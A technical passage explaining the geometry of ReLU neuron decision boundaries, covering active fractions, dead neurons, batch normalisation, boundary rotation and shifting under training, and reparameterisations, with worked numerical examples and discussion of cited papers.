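Let μ be the mean of the data and Σ its covariance matrix, which has the variance of each input on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of inputs elsewhere. Since z = w·x + b is linear in x, its average over the data is w·μ + b, the pre-activation of the mean input. The variance of z is wᵀΣw, the sum of wᵢwⱼΣᵢⱼ over all i and j. The bias does not affect the variance, because adding the same number to every z leaves their spread unchanged.

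The standardised offset is the average of z divided by its standard deviation:

(w·μ + b)/√(wᵀΣw).

Dividing the top and bottom by ‖w‖ turns this into (u·μ + b̂)/√(uᵀΣu), the signed distance of the data mean from the boundary divided by the standard deviation of the data along u. An offset of 2 means that the mean lies two standard deviations from the boundary on the active side, and −2 means that it lies equally far on the inactive side.

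If the inputs are Gaussian, so is z, and the offset determines the active fraction exactly. The offset is m/s, where m is the mean of z and s is its standard deviation. The neuron is active when z > 0, or equivalently when (z − m)/s > −m/s. The left side follows the standard Gaussian distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. Because this distribution is symmetric, the neuron is active with probability Φ(m/s), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below t. An offset of 0 gives an active fraction of 50%, 1 gives 84%, 2 gives 98% and 3 gives 99.87%. Offsets of −1, −2 and −3 give 16%, 2% and 0.13%.

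For the example neuron and data with mean (3, 2), m is 9 + 8 − 10 = 7. The active fraction then depends on the covariance:

| Variances of the two inputs | Covariance | Standard deviation of z | Standardised offset | Active fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 5 | 1.40 | 91.9% |
| 4 and 1 | 0 | 7.21 | 0.97 | 83.4% |
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 6.08 | 1.15 | 87.5% |
| 1 and 1 | −0.5 | 3.61 | 1.94 | 97.4% |

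The mean is 1.4 units from the boundary in every row. In the second row, the first input varies more, so more of the data reach the boundary. In the third, the two inputs tend to rise and fall together, and since both weights are positive, their variations add up. In the last row, the inputs tend to move in opposite directions, so their variations partly cancel.

The standardised offset stays the same when we rescale the neuron, and also when we move the origin, since the mean and the bias then change together. It also stays the same when we measure one input in different units and adjust its weight to match, although distances in the input space change. The standardised offset therefore doesn't depend on the scaling of earlier layers, as distances in deeper layers do.

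### When the Gaussian formula fails

Real inputs are rarely Gaussian, but z is often close to Gaussian. Mobahi and Bartlett (2026) use this in *Hilbert Operator for Progressive Encoding (HOPE)* to compress trained networks without any data. They argue that z is a sum over many inputs, and that such sums approach a Gaussian distribution as the number of inputs grows, whatever the shape of the data. They acknowledge that inputs from an earlier ReLU layer are never negative, whereas Gaussian inputs sometimes would be. They respond that the calculation uses only the distribution of the pre-activations, so the inputs themselves need not be Gaussian.

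The argument is strongest for a weight vector unrelated to the structure of the data. But training may produce a particular direction because the data fall into separate groups along it. Suppose z is −1 on 90% of inputs and 9 on the other 10%. Its mean is −0.9 + 0.9 = 0, so the standardised offset is 0 and the formula gives an active fraction of 50%, although the true fraction is 10%. A neuron that detects something rare will often have a lopsided distribution like this one.

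The offset limits the active fraction whatever the shape of the distribution. Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, implies that a neuron with a positive offset t is inactive on at most 1/(1 + t²) of the data. For t = 1.4 that is 34%, so the example neuron is active on at least 66% of any data with that offset, compared with 92% if the data is Gaussian. This gap is a good reason to measure the active fraction directly on real inputs when they are available.

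### Why a nearby boundary can miss almost all the data

Comparing the distance |b̂| with the typical length of an input is badly misleading in high dimensions. Suppose a neuron receives 1,000 independent standard Gaussian inputs. The squared length of an input vector is a sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so a typical length is √1000, or about 31.6. Lengths vary little around this value. *A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations* (Steinwart, 2019) gives bounds for Gaussian vectors that put the standard deviation of the length between 0.5 and 0.71 in this example.

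If the neuron's normalised bias is b̂ = −3, its boundary is 3 units from the origin. The covariance matrix is the identity, so the standard deviation along any unit vector u is 1. The standardised offset is therefore −3, and the neuron is active on only 0.13% of inputs. A sketch would misleadingly show the boundary cutting the data almost in half, because 3 units is less than a tenth of the length of a typical input.

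An input's length combines its extent in 1,000 perpendicular directions, but the neuron responds to only one of them. A neuron with b̂ = −3 would be active on 0.13% of standard Gaussian data in two dimensions, just as it is in 1,000. The sketch would be right in two dimensions, because most inputs would have lengths below 2. The spread along u, which is 1 in both cases, is the right number to compare with |b̂|.

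### Inputs of a fixed length

Some networks give all of a neuron's inputs the same length. RMSNorm, for instance, rescales every vector with d entries to length √d, before any learned rescaling of the entries. If every input has length r and θ is the angle between the input and u, then u·x = r cos θ. The neuron is active when u·x + b̂ > 0, which becomes

cos θ > −b̂/r.

The inputs lie on a sphere of radius r, and the boundary cuts off a spherical cap, centred on the direction u, where the neuron is active. If b̂ is zero, the cap is half the sphere. A positive b̂ makes it larger and a negative b̂ makes it smaller. If b̂ is greater than r, the boundary misses the sphere and the neuron is active on every input. If b̂ is −r or lower, the neuron is active on none.

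For the example neuron, b̂ = −2. With inputs of length 4, the condition is cos θ > 0.5, so the neuron is active on inputs within 60 degrees of u. If the inputs point in all directions equally often, the neuron is active on a third of them in two dimensions, a quarter in three and about 6% in ten. In 1,000 dimensions it is active on almost none, because nearly all directions are almost perpendicular to u.

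The same reasoning explains the neuron with 1,000 inputs. With r = 31.6 and b̂ = −3, the neuron is active within 84.6 degrees of u. The angle between u and a random direction in 1,000 dimensions averages 90 degrees with a standard deviation of only 1.8 degrees, so 84.6 degrees is three standard deviations below the average. Again, only about 0.13% of directions fall in the active range, even though it extends nearly 90 degrees from u.

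### Neurons that are always on or never on

A boundary can also miss the data entirely. Steinwart classifies neurons by the position of a given data set relative to the boundary:

| Class | Steinwart's term | Where the data lie | Output on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary inside the data | fully active | some inputs strictly on each side | bends at the boundary |
| Always on | semi-active | all on the active side, or some on the boundary | w·x + b for every input |
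| Never on | inactive | all on the inactive side or the boundary | 0 for every input |

The ReLU never sets an always-on neuron's output to zero, so the neuron is a linear function on these data. Steinwart points out that in a network with one hidden layer, the always-on neurons add up to a single linear function, and that deleting the never-on neurons after training doesn't change any output on the data.

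A never-on neuron is also hard to train. Training changes each weight in proportion to a gradient, the rate at which the error changes with that weight. Where z is negative, small changes to the weights leave the output at zero, so the gradient is zero. Steinwart calls a never-on neuron dead if the gradients for its weights and bias are zero on every subset of the data. Common software also sets the gradient to zero at z = 0, which makes every never-on neuron dead. In a first layer, a dead neuron stays dead if training uses only these gradients and the same data. In a deeper layer, it may recover because training still changes the earlier neurons, which can move its inputs across the boundary.

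Rister and Rubin (2020), in *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks*, use a stricter definition, in which a neuron is dead if every input in the network's domain lies on its inactive side or boundary. By this definition, a first-layer neuron with a nonzero weight is never dead if every vector is a possible input, because some of those vectors lie on its active side. Steinwart's definition is the one that predicts whether a neuron can learn from a given data set.

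### What zero biases imply at the start of training

Many networks start training with random weights and zero biases. Every first-layer boundary then passes through the origin, so each neuron's class depends on how the data lie around that point. Steinwart first considers a single input scaled to run from 0 to 1. Each neuron's boundary is the point 0, at the edge of the data. Neurons with negative weights are never on, so on average half the layer is dead from the start. Neurons with positive weights are always on, so they are linear on the data, and therefore so is the whole network. If the input runs from −1 to 1 instead, every neuron's boundary lies inside the data.

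To see whether this slows learning, Steinwart trained networks with 16, 128 and 1,024 hidden neurons on a tent-shaped function with its peak at 1/3. With zero biases, none of them learned it within 250 passes through the data. Steinwart then chose each boundary's position at random between 0 and 1 and set the bias to match, and the two larger networks approximated the function well in 250 passes. These are toy problems, but the results show that training may not move boundaries far enough to make up for poor starting positions.

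With more inputs, the outcome depends on how widely the data spread in direction. Steinwart proves that a neuron with zero bias and symmetrically distributed random weights is equally likely to be always on or never on. Each has the probability that a random weight vector has a non-negative dot product with every data point. In two dimensions, suppose all inputs lie within 10 degrees of some direction and all weight directions are equally likely. The weight vectors that keep the neuron always on span 160 of the 360 degrees, so 44% of neurons are always on, 44% are never on and 11% have their boundary inside the data.

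At one extreme, the data set is a single nonzero point, and Rister and Rubin show that a symmetric random neuron is inactive on it with probability 1/2, because flipping the signs of all the neuron's parameters swaps its two sides. At the other extreme, the inputs are non-negative and include a point along every coordinate axis, so a neuron is never on only if all d of its weights are negative. This has probability 2⁻ᵈ, or about 0.1% for d = 10. Steinwart notes that the probability is hard to calculate for real data because it depends on the data's unknown geometry, and suggests checking by experiment whether too many neurons are never on at initialization.

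Starting every neuron with the same small positive bias makes never-on neurons less likely but always-on neurons more likely. It also moves the boundaries very little. A common scheme draws each weight with variance 2/d, which gives weight vectors of length about √2, so a bias of 0.1 puts the boundary only 0.07 units from the origin. Steinwart proposes choosing a random point p among the data for each neuron, for example a random weighted average of a few training inputs, and setting b = −w·p so that the boundary passes through p whatever the direction of w.

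### Batch normalisation makes the offset a parameter

Batch normalisation is a step that many networks apply between the weighted sum and the ReLU. During training, a network processes its examples in small groups called batches. For each neuron, the step subtracts the batch average of z, which we again call m, and divides by the batch standard deviation s. It then multiplies by a learned number γ and adds a learned number β:

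ẑ = γ(z − m)/s + β.

The ReLU receives ẑ instead of z. The raw bias b has no effect on ẑ because it adds the same amount to z and m. Training therefore never changes b, and many designers leave it out.

At the batch mean, z equals m and ẑ equals β, so the batch mean is on the active side if β is positive and on the inactive side if β is negative. Over the batch, ẑ has mean β and standard deviation |γ|, so the standardised offset is β/|γ|. Software adds a tiny constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, which matters only for a neuron whose z hardly varies. A negative γ reverses the weight vector, so −u points into the active side, but the offset is still β/|γ|.

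For the example neuron, a batch with mean (3, 2) and independent inputs of variance 1 gives m = 7 and s = 5. With γ = 2 and β = −1, the offset is −0.5. If the inputs are Gaussian, the neuron is active on about 31% of them, compared with 92% before normalisation. Changing the raw bias from −10 to +10 raises m from 7 to 27 but leaves ẑ the same on every input.

We can find the boundary itself by folding the normalisation into the weights and bias, as Mobahi and Bartlett do. In this example, the folded weights γw/s are (1.2, 1.6) and the folded bias β + γ(b − m)/s is −1 + 0.4·(−17) = −7.8. On (4, 3) the folded neuron gives 4.8 + 4.8 − 7.8 = 1.8, which matches the unfolded calculation, 2·(14 − 7)/5 − 1. After training, a network uses running averages of m and s from its training batches, so the folded boundary is fixed. The ratio β/|γ| then describes the neuron's position relative to the training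 data, and may be wrong for data from another source.

The geometric account of batch normalisation comes from Balestriero and Baraniuk's *Batch Normalization Explained* (2022). They set γ = 1 and β = 0, so every boundary in a layer passes through the batch mean. They prove that, for fixed weights, this position minimises the total squared distance between the layer's boundaries and the data. This holds because the average of a set of numbers, here the values u·x, is the number with the smallest mean squared distance to them. The calculation uses no labels and works for random weights, so the boundaries move to the data before any learning takes place.

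Balestriero and Baraniuk also point out that the boundaries shift at random during training because each batch has a slightly different mean. For batches of 64 independent examples, the standard deviation of the mean along u is one eighth that of the data. They argue that these shifts reduce overfitting because the network has to keep training examples away from its final decision boundary.

Their choice of β = 0 fixes every standardised offset at zero. They report that this makes a negligible difference to performance, but trained networks usually learn β. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to learned β in *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks*. They prove that each boundary is a parallel copy of one through the batch mean, shifted by |β/γ| standard deviations of the batch. In the example, the shift is half a unit.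 (Their offset for a ReLU neuron is −β/γ, so its sign is the opposite of the one used here when γ is positive.) Without batch normalisation there is no such guarantee, because for any weights and any batch, some choice of biases puts all the data on one side of every boundary.

Qi and colleagues then trained pairs of networks that differed only in whether they used batch normalisation, and measured how close the boundaries were to the batch mean. They used the half-width of the smallest cube around the mean that reaches the boundary, which is |w·μ + b| divided by the sum of the absolute weights instead of by ‖w‖. For the example neuron without normalisation and a mean of (3, 2), the half-width is 7/7 = 1, and the square around (3, 2) touches the boundary at the square's corner (2, 1).

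On two synthetic data sets, they found a cube size for each layer at which almost all boundaries cut the cube with batch normalisation and almost none did without it. They made the same comparison in three hidden layers on each of three image data sets, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. At every half-width from 0.01 upwards, the share of boundaries that cut the cube was at least as large with batch normalisation as without it. For smaller cubes, the two shares differed by at most 5 percentage points.

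The evidence is clearest for the first layer, where both networks receive the same inputs. In deeper layers, each network has its own scale, so a cube of the same size may contain much of the data in one network and little in the other. The cube measure also doesn't account for the spread of the data, so it does not give active fractions. A boundary very close to the mean can have all the data on one side if the data hardly vary along u.

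In two dimensions, Qi and colleagues also counted the regions into which a layer's boundaries divide a square around the data. On one five-class data set, layers of 128 neurons produced an average of 6,552 regions with batch normalisation and 2,238 without. The maximum for 128 lines is 8,257. Most of the difference came from additional crossings inside the square, which are more common when the boundaries all pass close to its centre.

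### Counting on a sample

The most direct way to find the active fraction is to run a sample of inputs through the neuron and count how many activate it, which requires no assumption about the shape of the data. Kutomanov records the result as an activation signature, a list with a 1 for each input that activates the neuron and a 0 for each other input. On the inputs (4, 3), (0, 6), (2, 1), (1, 1) and (−3, 2), the example neuron has the signature 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and an active fraction of 40%. A neuron is never-on on a given sample if its signature is all zeros, and always-on if its signature is all ones.

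Kutomanov calculates that a layer of 2,048 neurons with 512 inputs each needs a sample of about 2.05 million input vectors for 99% confidence that every neuron's active fraction is accurate to within 5 percentage points. The calculation uses a bound that covers every possible hyperplane at once, and Kutomanov acknowledges that such bounds are often conservative. In a trained layer, the 2,048 hyperplanes are fixed. If the sample is independent of the training data, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives the same guarantee with about 2,600 input vectors.

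Estimating the active fraction to within 5 percentage points is not enough to distinguish a rarely active neuron from one that is never active. A neuron with an active fraction of 0.13% has about a 3% chance of being inactive on every input in a random sample of 2,600. As a rule of thumb, if a neuron is inactive on all n inputs in a random sample, we can be 95% confident that its true active fraction is below 3/n.

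To compare two neurons by their signatures, Kutomanov divides the number of inputs on which both are active by the number on which at least one is, and subtracts the result from 1. This Jaccard distance is 0 for identical signatures and 1 for neurons that are never active together. A second neuron with weights (0, 2) and bias −2 has the signature 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 on the five inputs above. Both neurons are active on two inputs and at least one is active on three, so the distance is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

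Kutomanov tested the method on two networks trained separately to decide whether a point in the plane lies inside an ellipse. Each had 32 hidden neurons and reached about 99% accuracy. The sample was 16,000 points spread evenly over a square. The individual boundaries looked quite different in the two networks, and neurons with the same number did not correspond. Kutomanov then paired each neuron in one network with a neuron in the other to minimize the total distance.

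Kutomanov reports an average distance between paired neurons of 0.1696 with compressed signatures, used to save time, and 0.1560 with the full ones. But the 32 distances listed for the pairs average about 0.18 in both cases. With the full signatures, half the distances are below 0.1, but two are above 0.8, so the neurons in those two pairs have almost no counterpart in the other network.

Kutomanov took the average as a sign of relatively high similarity, but did not measure the distance between unrelated layers. On a disc of evenly spread points, two boundaries through the centre whose directions differ by 15 degrees have a distance of about 0.15. With 32 random directions in a plane, neighbouring directions are only 11 degrees apart on average, so two unrelated layers might match almost as well.

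## Rotate or shift the boundary and find which inputs change side

Changing b̂ alone shifts the boundary parallel to itself, and changing u alone rotates it. An input changes state if it is on the active side of either the old or the new boundary, but not both. These inputs fill a slab after a shift and two opposite wedges after a rotation.

### Shifting: a slab of inputs switches

Changing the example neuron's b̂ from −2 to −3 (the raw bias from −10 to −15) moves the boundary one unit along u. The neuron was active where u·x > 2 and is now active where u·x > 3, so it switches off on exactly the inputs with 2 < u·x ≤ 3. These inputs form a slab that is one unit thick and extends without limit parallel to the boundary. The input (0, 3) has u·x = 2.4, so it lies in the slab, and its pre-activation falls from 2 to −3. The neuron stays active on (4, 3), which lies beyond the slab, but its output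 there falls from 14 to 9.

Shifting the boundary changes every input's signed distance to it by the same amount. Lowering b̂ can therefore turn the neuron off for some inputs but never on, and raising it does the reverse.

The number of inputs that switch depends on how much of the data lies in the slab. For independent Gaussian inputs with mean (3, 2) and variance 1, u·x has mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. Lowering b̂ from −2 to −3 reduces the active fraction from 92% to 66%. Lowering it again to −4 reduces the fraction to 27%. The second drop is larger because the second slab contains the data mean.

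### Rotating: two wedges switch

Rotating u by 53 degrees, from (0.6, 0.8) to (1, 0), while keeping b̂ at −2 moves the boundary to the vertical line x₁ = 2. The old and new boundaries are both two units from the origin, so each is tangent to the circle of radius 2 centered there, at its own foot point. In higher dimensions the circle becomes a sphere of radius |b̂|, and the boundary stays tangent to it as u rotates.

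The two lines cross at (2, 1) and divide the plane into four wedges. The neuron switches off for inputs in the upper-left wedge, such as (0, 4), whose signed distance falls from 1.2 to −2. It switches on for inputs in the lower-right wedge, such as (3, −1), whose signed distance rises from −1 to 1. Its state doesn't change for inputs in the other two wedges.

If u′ is the new unit normal, the signed distance of an input x changes by (u′ − u)·x. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, and two unit vectors at an angle θ are 2 sin(θ/2) apart. So the change is at most

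2‖x‖ sin(θ/2).

For (0, 4) and a turn of 53 degrees, this limit is 3.58, and the actual change is 3.2. The origin's signed distance doesn't change, and the inputs farthest from the origin can have the largest changes in signed distance.

In high dimensions, rotating the boundary changes most inputs' signed distances by much less than the maximum possible for their length. If an input has 1,000 independent standard Gaussian coordinates, its typical length is 31.6, so a 5-degree rotation could change its signed distance by up to 2.76. But the standard deviation of the change is only 0.087, because most inputs are nearly perpendicular to u′ − u.

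If the bias is zero and the data are rotationally symmetric around the origin, the share of inputs that switch depends only on the angle θ between u and u′. Only an input's projection onto the plane containing u and u′ matters, and this projection is equally likely to point in any direction in the plane. An input switches if its projection falls in one of two wedges of angle θ, so the share is 2θ/2π = θ/π, or about 30% for a rotation of 53 degrees. Half of these inputs switch off and half switch on, so the active fraction stays at 50%, and the rotation can be detected by comparing activation signatures but not active fractions.

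Chaudhari and Moura apply the same geometry to two fixed inputs and a random neuron. They add an entry to each input for the bias and show that a random boundary separates the two inputs with probability φ/π, where φ is the angle between the extended inputs. For example, the inputs (4, 3) and (1, 1) become (4, 3, 1) and (1, 1, 1), which are 25 degrees apart. If the weights and bias are independent standard Gaussians, 14% of random neurons are active on exactly one of them.

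### Editing the raw parameters mixes the two moves

Changing w alone usually changes b̂ as well. Halving the example neuron's weights to (1.5, 2) moves the boundary from distance 2 to 4. Setting the second weight to zero, to test whether the second input matters, turns u to (1, 0) but also moves the boundary from distance 2 to 3.33. Multiplying the new unit normal by the old length and keeping b rotates the boundary without shifting it, which gives weights (5, 0) and bias −10.

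The input (3, −1) becomes active under the pure rotation but stays inactive if we only delete the second weight.

Weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks weights slightly at every step, has a similar effect. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, describe applying it to w but not to b as common and good practice. With b unchanged, shrinking the example neuron's weights by 1% moves its boundary from distance 2 to about 2.02, unless the rest of the training step compensates.

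### Pivoting about the data mean

Rotation about the origin can move the boundary a long way relative to the data if the data lie far from the origin. For a data mean 100 units away, a turn of one degree can change the mean's signed distance by as much as 1.75. To keep this signed distance fixed, we need u′·μ + b̂′ = u·μ + b̂, so we set

b̂′ = b̂ + (u − u′)·μ.

As the boundary rotates, it then stays tangent to a sphere centred on the mean μ instead of the origin. If μ lies on the boundary, the sphere has radius zero and the boundary rotates about μ.

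In the example, a mean of (3, 2) has signed distance 1.4. Turning u to (1, 0) about this mean gives b̂′ = 1.4 − 3 = −1.6. With the weight vector's length still 5, the new weights are (5, 0) and the new bias is −8. The table compares this with the other edits:

| Edit | Weights | Bias | b̂ | Signed distance of (3, 2) | State at (0, 4) | State at (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (3, 4) | −10 | −2 | 1.4 | active | inactive |
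| shift by one unit | (3, 4) | −15 | −3 | 0.4 | active | inactive |
| rotate about the origin | (5, 0) | −10 | −2 | 1 | inactive | active |
| rotate about (3, 2) | (5, 0) | −8 | −1.6 | 1.4 | inactive | active |
| halve the weights only | (1.5, 2) | −10 | −4 | −0.6 | inactive | inactive |
| delete the second weight | (3, 0) | −10 | −3.33 | −0.33 | inactive | inactive |

For Gaussian data that vary equally in all directions, rotating the boundary about the mean leaves the active fraction unchanged. Any effect on the network then comes from which inputs activate the neuron, not how many, so this rotation is the better test of whether the neuron's direction matters. If the data vary more in some directions than others, we can preserve the active fraction by keeping the standardised offset t fixed, which requires b̂′ = ts′ − u′·μ, where s′ is the standard deviation of the data along u′.

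### What one gradient step does

Training usually rotates and shifts a boundary at the same time. Consider a step based on a single input x on which the neuron is active, and let g be the rate at which the network's error changes with the neuron's output. The output is w·x + b, so a small increase in the weight wᵢ changes it xᵢ times as much, and a small increase in b changes it by the same amount. The gradient is therefore gx for the weights and g for the bias. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a small number η, the learning rate. Writing c for −ηg, the new parameters are

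w′ = w + cx and b′ = b + c.

If the neuron is inactive on x, neither parameter changes.

Suppose the example neuron's output of 14 on (4, 3) is too high, and c = −0.1. The weights become (2.6, 3.7) and the bias −10.1, so the output falls to 11.4. The weight vector turns 1.8 degrees away from the input and shortens from 5 to 4.52, and the boundary's distance from the origin grows from 2 to 2.23. Almost all of this increase comes from the shorter weight vector, since the distance would have been 2.21 with the bias still at −10.

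The step also changes the pre-activation of any other input y by c(x·y + 1), so lowering the output on x raises the pre-activation wherever x·y < −1. For example, the step that lowers the output on x = (4, 3) raises the pre-activation of (−10, 9.9) from −0.4 to 0.53, so the neuron becomes active there.

The angle of the turn depends on two parts of the update, one along w and one perpendicular to it. In the example, these have lengths 0.48 and 0.14, and the first shortens w. The tangent of the angle is 0.14/(5 − 0.48), so the angle is 1.8 degrees. *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (2026) derives this formula for any optimiser and includes weight decay.

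A common shortcut estimates the rotation angle by dividing the update's length by the weight vector's length, here 0.5/5 = 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) show in *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* that this relies on the update being perpendicular to the weights. In the large training runs they studied, the part of the update along the weights had little direct effect on the angle, so the shortcut works better there than in this example. Real steps also average over many inputs, and optimisers such as Adam rescale each coordinate, so the update need not point along any one input.

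### How far noise can turn a boundary

Chen and Ge study the training noise that comes from choosing examples at random at each step. They prove that a perturbation ε about as long as the weight vector w can turn the boundary by any angle. In the extreme case, ε is slightly longer than w and points in the opposite direction, which turns the weight vector by 180 degrees.

They find the same weakness in weight normalisation, which trains a vector v and divides it by its length to get the direction. When v is short, noise can turn it just as easily. They extend the argument to batch normalisation.

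The condition on the length of ε is essential. If ε is shorter than w, the tip of w + ε lies within a ball of radius ‖ε‖ around the tip of w. The direction farthest from w is the one that just touches this ball. It forms a right triangle with hypotenuse ‖w‖ and opposite side ‖ε‖, so the turn is at most

arcsin(‖ε‖/‖w‖).

A small perturbation can turn a boundary by a large angle only if the weight vector is also short. A perturbation 1% as long as the weight vector turns it by at most 0.6 degrees, one 10% as long by at most 5.7 degrees, and one half as long by at most 30 degrees. Chen and Ge illustrate the problem in two dimensions by adding 0.001 to each parameter, which can turn a boundary by 30 degrees or more only if the weight vector is shorter than about 0.003.

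Chen and Ge expect weight vectors to be short because large weights can cause overfitting and weight decay pushes weights towards zero. But Kosson and colleagues show that weight decay need not make them vanish. Noisy updates tend to lengthen a weight vector, and the length settles where this balances the decay. For AdamW, a widely used optimiser, they predict that the average turn per step is then

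√(2ηλ(1 − β)/(1 + β)) radians,

where λ is the strength of the weight decay and β controls how much of the previous steps' direction carries over. With η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and β = 0.9, this is about 0.19 degrees.

The formula assumes that noise dominates the updates and that normalisation makes the network's output independent of the length of w. Kosson and colleagues tested their predictions on the image classifier ResNet-50 and a 124-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2. The average turn settled at the predicted values in normalised layers and was often close to them in layers without normalisation. An individual neuron with an unusually short weight vector could still turn much faster than the average.

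Instability is more likely early in training, when weight vectors that start shorter than their eventual length turn too fast. When Kosson and colleagues controlled the turning rate directly, training depended much less on warmup, the common practice of starting with a low learning rate. This supports part of Chen and Ge's argument, since a low learning rate limits how far short vectors turn.

With plain gradient descent on normalised weights, length matters even more, because shortening the weight vector also increases its gradient. Graldi, Orvieto and Koloskova (2026) show in *From Learning Rates to Rotational Schedules* that the turn then depends on η/‖w‖², so halving the length roughly quadruples a small turn. They designed a learning-rate schedule to produce a chosen rotation at each step, and it improved on tuned standard schedules in language-model pretraining.

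### Fast turning can also be useful

A short weight vector turns quickly under a consistent gradient as well as under noise. *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024) describes an early phase of training, in networks with very small initial weights, when the neurons' weight vectors turn a lot but hardly change length. The vectors start out pointing in all directions and end up close to just a few. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) proves that, in a network of two neurons with small initial weights, this alignment takes time proportional to the vectors' initial length.

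*SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) reports that, in a network with two inputs and 1,000 neurons, each neuron turned towards one of two opposite target directions, depending on the sign of its outgoing weight. By step 3,540, well before the network fitted the data, every neuron was within 0.05 radians (2.9 degrees) of its target. The neurons also aligned before fitting in all 60 runs with 20 inputs and 4, 16 or 64 neurons. A large turn in one step is therefore not in itself a sign of trouble, and it is more useful to check whether successive turns go in the same direction.

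### Training the angle and distance directly

Chen and Ge's remedy is the parameterisation described earlier, in which angles determine u. In three dimensions, u = (cos θ₁, sin θ₁ cos θ₂, sin θ₁ sin θ₂). They prove that a very small change to the angles turns u by no more than the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Ten angles that each change by 0.001 radians therefore turn the boundary by at most 0.0032 radians, or 0.18 degrees, whatever the slope.

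Some angles affect u more than others. In three dimensions, changing θ₂ turns u only sin θ₁ times as much as the same change in θ₁. In higher dimensions, the effect of each further angle is multiplied by another sine. For a random direction in 1,000 dimensions, the last angle typically has about 4% of the first angle's effect. Chen and Ge say this product of sines could make gradients vanish, but report that this did not happen when they chose the initial directions uniformly at random.

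The latest version of Chen and Ge's NeurIPS paper, from October 2024, includes two small experiments that track the boundaries. The first trained 100 neurons to fit a wavy function of one input. With the usual weights and bias, or with weight or batch normalisation, some boundaries jumped by as much as 65,536 units in a single step. With the new parameters, no boundary moved by more than one unit in a step. With one input, the boundary is at −b/w, so a weight passing close to zero sends it far away. If b = −1, reducing the weight from 0.1 to 0.0001 moves the boundary from 10 to 10,000. Many boundaries ended up far outside the data, where they were useless.

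The second experiment trained 10 neurons to separate two classes of points in the plane. The other methods turned some boundaries by up to 180 degrees in one step, but the new parameters kept the turns small. In both experiments, the new parameters allowed a learning rate ten times as high.

The gains on standard benchmarks are less dramatic. Across seven small regression data sets, the new parameters gave the lowest average error on six, and batch normalisation was best on the seventh. On ImageNet32, a set of 1.3 million small images in 1,000 categories, a six-layer network reached these accuracies (in percent) for three batch sizes:

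| Method | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| usual weights and bias | 38.3 | 37.0 | 35.0 |
| batch normalisation | 42.8 | 41.9 | 41.4 |
| angles and distance | 40.8 | 41.7 | 41.3 |
| angles and distance, with centred inputs | 43.1 | 43.6 | 42.7 |

Centring each layer's inputs on the batch mean makes the boundary rotate about that mean instead of the origin. Without centring, the new parameters did slightly worse than batch normalisation at every batch size. On full-size ImageNet images, the larger ResNet-18 reached 67.2% accuracy with angles and centring and 66.9% with batch normalisation. The best learning rate was the same for both. The experiments support Chen and Ge's account of unstable boundaries in small networks, but much of the benefit in larger ones may come from centring.

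### Learning by shifts alone

If training changes only the biases, the boundaries can shift but not rotate. Changing b by Δ moves a neuron's boundary by Δ/‖w‖, so the same change moves the boundary farther when the weight vector is shorter.

Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, prove that a sufficiently wide network with fixed random weights can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs by adjusting only its biases, which shifts the neurons' boundaries without rotating them. This works because a large enough random layer very probably contains close copies of all the neurons a suitable network would need. Very negative biases switch off the other neurons by shifting their boundaries beyond the inputs.

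Williams and colleagues also trained a network with 32,000 hidden neurons on seven image-classification tasks, keeping the same random weights for all seven and training only a separate set of biases for each. On most tasks, it did about as well as a fully trained network of the same size, with 32,000 trainable parameters per task instead of about 25 million.

A comparison of bias training with a method that keeps or removes each neuron without moving its boundary tested whether the biases merely switch neurons off. On handwritten digits, with 10,000 neurons, bias training reached 93.4% accuracy and the removal method reached 91.9%. The removal method kept 4,527 neurons. In the bias-trained network, 6,226 neurons had outputs that varied appreciably between images, and ignoring the rest lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Bias training leaves many neurons nearly unused, but it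 also benefits from adjusting the others.

Chaudhari and Moura explain how this kind of training proceeds in a network with one hidden layer. In the gradient step above, x appears in the weight change but not in the bias change. An input therefore affects the biases only through the network's error on it and its activation code, which lists the neurons active on it. If two inputs have the same code, a small bias step changes the network's output on both by the same amount, however far apart the inputs are.

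As long as no boundary crosses a training input, the codes stay fixed and the output is a linear function of the biases. Training is then ordinary least squares with the codes as the explanatory variables. When a boundary crosses an input, that input's code changes, which gives a new least-squares problem.

Chaudhari and Moura trained networks of four widths on 30 inputs and counted how many neurons had switched between active and inactive on an average input by the end of training. The number rose from 32 in a network of 256 neurons to 231 in one of 16,384, but the share fell from 12.5% to 1.4%. In a wider network, smaller changes in the biases produce the same change in the output, so each boundary sweeps across a thinner slab. The final predictions were also compared with those of a single least-squares fit that held each neuron's state on each input fixed. The difference was 17% of the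 change the fit made to the predictions in the narrowest network and 1.5% in the widest.

This is quite different from the construction in Williams and colleagues' proof, which moves most boundaries all the way past the data. Even the narrowest of Chaudhari and Moura's networks had far more neurons than training inputs, so small shifts could fit the data with few changes of state.

The pattern of states on the training inputs also matters during training. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* studies very wide networks with one hidden layer, trained with weight decay and a vanishing amount of added noise. It proves that the vectors formed by each neuron's weights and bias end up along a limited number of directions, each with a different pattern of active, inactive and on-boundary training inputs. In such a network, moving one neuron's boundary to the position of another neuron's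 different boundary therefore changes the state of at least one training input.

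## Decide what the direction and the output value mean

People usually read a neuron as a template, where the unit normal u represents the feature the neuron responds to and a larger output means a stronger match. Oursland (2024), in *Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics*, traces this idea to the threshold neurons of McCulloch, Pitts and Rosenblatt, and argues instead that a small output indicates a match.

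### What a large output shows

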